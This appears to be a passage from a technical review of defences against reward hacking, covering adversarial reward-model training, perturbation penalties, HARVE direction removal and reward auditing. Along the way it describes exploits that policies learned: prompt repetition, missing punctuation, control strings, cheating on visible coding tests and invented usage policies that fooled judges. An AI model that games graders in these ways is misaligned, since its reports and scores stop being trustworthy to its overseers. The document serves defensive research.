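They didn't test enforced structured fields either. A pipeline could require the policy to put its final answer in a separate field, and could assign a reward of 0 if that field is empty. This would catch empty responses without relying on the judge, but a policy could still fill the field with a word such as "Okay".

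Filters that try to detect manipulated text have also done poorly. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack in which three such filters missed 40% to 100% of the manipulated inputs. Two looked for text with unusual perplexity and would probably do no better against control strings, which have low perplexity.

### Defences for reward models that output scores

Other recent defences protect scalar reward models. Their results may not carry over to Yes-or-No judges, but they address the same problem of a policy that learns to exploit its grader.

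One approach is to train an attacker. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model that looks for overrated responses. Its reward is

$$R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y)$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the score from another reward model and $\lambda$ is a weight greater than 1. The formula applies only if $R_1$ is above average for the prompt. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target rates highly and the other model rates very poorly. It found that one leading reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation.

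Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such responses to the training data as examples to reject, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. Policies trained with the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. The method also can't find responses that both reward models overrate.

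Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, give further evidence that variety matters. They altered responses in several ways, including typing errors, word swaps and unrelated sentences, and penalised the reward model whenever the altered version $y'$ scored higher than the original $y$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(y') - s(y)\bigr)^2$$

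Training against one type of change often gave little protection against others. Training against several types together made the models more robust and reduced reward hacking in policies trained with them. For a one-word judge, the equivalent would be to penalise changes that lower the logit gap $F$.

It is also possible to edit the final readout without any retraining. *HARVE* (2026) identifies directions in the hidden state that are associated with reward hacking and removes them from the vector that produces the score. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the new vector is

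$$w' = w - (w \cdot u)\,u$$

In the earlier worked example, this would change the decision direction from $(1, -2, 0.5)$ to $(-0.6, -0.8, 0.5)$. The added characters, which had lowered $F$ by 2.5, would no longer affect it. But $F$ for the original wrong response would fall from 2 to −0.9, so the judge would now approve it with or without those characters. The loss is this large because the example has only three dimensions, and removing one discards a lot of useful information. With thousands of dimensions, the loss can be much smaller. *HARVE* reports that, in tests on eight reward models, the method resisted hacking better than fine-tuning did and preserved general performance.

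An audit during training leaves the reward model as it is and reduces the reward for suspicious responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an attacker to exploit a reward model, and an auditor to recognise the exploits from that model's internal activations. If the auditor gives a response a probability $A$ of being genuine, the policy receives

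$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strict the audit is. With $\gamma = 1$, a Yes worth 1 would be worth only 0.1 if the auditor put the chance that the response was genuine at 10%. This suits rewards of 0 and 1, which the audit can only lower. A negative score would move up towards zero.

In coding tasks where a Llama-3.1-8B policy could cheat on visible tests, it cheated in 56.9% of cases after ordinary training and in 18.4% with the auditor. Retraining the reward model on the same attacks reduced cheating less, to 32.3%. These rates depend on GPT-4's judgement of which solutions counted as cheating.

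A second judge could also serve as an auditor, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A related approach, averaging the scores of several reward models, reduced cheating to 40.6% in the same experiment. Beigi and colleagues note that reward models trained on the same data can share its biases. Separately trained judges can share weaknesses too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 gave high marks to invented usage policies that a model had learned to write for a different judge.
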